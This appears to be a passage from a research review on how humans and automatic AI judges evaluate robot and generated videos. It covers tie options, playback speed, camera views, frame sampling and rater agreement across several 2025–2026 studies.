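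*CoVEBench* (2026) included a "Tie (Unclear)" option because differences between edited videos are often too subtle to see. By contrast, the eight experts in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) had to choose between two generated videos after seeing a reference video. A forced choice records even a very slight preference. If raters slightly favour whichever video is on the left, randomising the videos' positions cancels this out. Randomising does not help if the display makes one kind of motion look better, because the video with that motion has the same advantage on either side.

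What researchers leave out can also mislead raters. *VibeVideoBench* had people compare only the videos that the systems managed to produce. When the researchers scored each missing video as zero in their automatic ranking, one system fell from fourth place to seventh and another rose from ninth to sixth. The same could happen in a robot study that discarded attempts with incomplete recordings.

Some annotators see a proposed score before they give their own. For the training data in *RoboJudge* (2026), three AI models proposed scores for each generated robot video, and people then corrected the scores. This saves time, but people may leave a proposed score unchanged when they are unsure.

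In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), annotators compared videos in pairs and also rated them one at a time. When the individual ratings clearly contradicted a paired choice, the researchers used the ratings. That rule would be doubtful for judging speed, because adaptation to earlier clips should distort individual ratings more than comparisons.

### Display choices in nine protocols

In this table, "not stated" means that the paper does not give the detail, and a dash marks a detail that is unconfirmed.

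| Protocol | Length | Speed | Cameras | Shared viewpoint and start | Replay or pause | Tie or "can't tell" | Tests a display choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atreya and colleagues | Until success or a time limit | Live | Rater in the room; wrist and external cameras record | Start closely matched; rater's position not stated | Not stated | Tie, according to the appendix | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Up to a time limit (20 to 150 s in the task-specific tests) | Live | Rater in the room; two or three cameras on most robots | Same start; rater's position not stated | Not stated | Tie | No |
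| Jangir and colleagues | "Short" | — | — | Same start; viewpoint — | — | Tie | Only whether written answers help |
| *PAWS* | — | — | — | — | Play, pause and stop | — | — |
| *Residual Reward Models* | — | — | — | — | — | "Equal", discouraged | — |
| *WorldJen* | 10 s or less | — | Generated view | Same prompt | Clips loop; at least 10 s of viewing | Neither | — |
| *VibeVideoBench* | — | — | Generated view | Same prompt | Synchronised players | Tie or "both bad" | — |
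| *Persistent Robot World Models* | — | — | Generated view | Same reference video | — | Neither | — |
| *ManimCode* (2026) | Varies | — | Animation | Same request | — | "About the same" | Length |

The table shows where display effects could arise, but not how large they are. Playback speed can't affect live comparisons. Recordings give every rater the same view, so all raters miss whatever that view hides.

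Playback speed matters more as recordings get longer. Nguyen and colleagues give their humanoid robot up to 150 seconds per task, and a recording of that length would take 37.5 seconds to watch at four times normal speed. Speeding up recordings could save a labelling project a lot of time, but the project would need to tell raters the speed and record it with the labels, because viewers often fail to notice smaller changes of speed.

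*ManimCode*, a study of educational animations, found no detectable preference for longer videos. This is weak evidence because a single annotator judged 98 pairs, and a test of that size would miss a true 60-to-40 preference about half the time. The videos also differed in content, which could have hidden a preference for longer videos if those videos were worse in other ways.

### How well raters agree

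*OmniVR* (2026) reports one of the clearer agreement figures, for restored archive footage. Twelve annotators each made 1,935 comparisons, watching both versions side by side in sync. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If both answers were equally common, two annotators gave the same answer about 83% of the time.

*VQ-Jarvis* (2026) had three volunteers judge each pair of restored videos and showed some pairs again later to check whether they gave the same answers. The viewpoint study by de Heuvel and colleagues did not include this check.

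Human raters and automatic judges usually agree more on rankings than on individual labels. In *RobotArena ∞*, human raters and an automatic judge ranked the six policies identically. In *VibeVideoBench*, the human and automatic rankings had a correlation of 0.98. But in *ManimCode*, the annotator and the automatic judge agreed on only 69% of pairs for content and 65% for presentation, even excluding pairs on which either had no preference. A ranking averages over many choices, so it can be stable even if people disagree about many individual pairs.

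Nguyen and colleagues checked whether different sites led to the same ranking. They repeatedly split the sites into two groups and ranked the models separately in each. For two types of robot, the groups put about 85% of model pairs in the same order. For the third, a low-cost arm, the figure was 59%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

None of these figures compares people's ratings of a video with an independent physical measurement of success.

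### Software that judges videos

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robot policies, describes a shift from human judges to trained or simulated ones. *R2S-Eval* (2026), for example, has an AI model choose between two robot videos in place of a person. How such models respond to a change of camera or frames matters to anyone who uses their choices as labels, but it is not evidence of how people respond.

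Liang and colleagues scored 27 automatic judges from 0 to 1 on how well they detected progress and setbacks in the team's robot videos. Hiding the decisive view lowered the score of nearly every judge they tested this way. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 0.56 to 0.49. Robometer's fell from 0.58 to 0.53, although *Robometer* (2026) describes training data selected partly for their variety of viewpoints. Changing the main camera also changed the verdicts more often than rerunning the same video did.

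Extra cameras helped judges that accept each view as a separate input. One version of Robo-Dopamine improved from 0.48 to 0.57. Another judge, which received all the views tiled into one picture, did not improve. Unlike the 2017 raters, none of the judges had the option to report that it could not see enough.

It is unclear which single camera is best. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini trained robots most successfully when they judged from an external camera alone, because the gripper often blocked the wrist camera's view. But *ROVER* (2025) reports that every method it tested did best with the wrist camera, probably because the external cameras sometimes couldn't see the objects or the gripper. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both results may be correct.

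An automatic judge in *WorldGym* (2025) was significantly less accurate when given only the first and last frames than when given the whole video. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) looks for the frame that most resembles a successful ending instead of relying on the last frame, where the robot's arm may be covering the result.

*RoboJev* (2026) describes a judge that receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last image from every other camera. In a 30-second attempt, the frames are about 3.3 seconds apart, so a mistake visible for one second has only about a 30% chance of appearing in any of them. These gaps matter little if the judge only has to decide whether the task is complete at the end, but they could hide a collision along the way.
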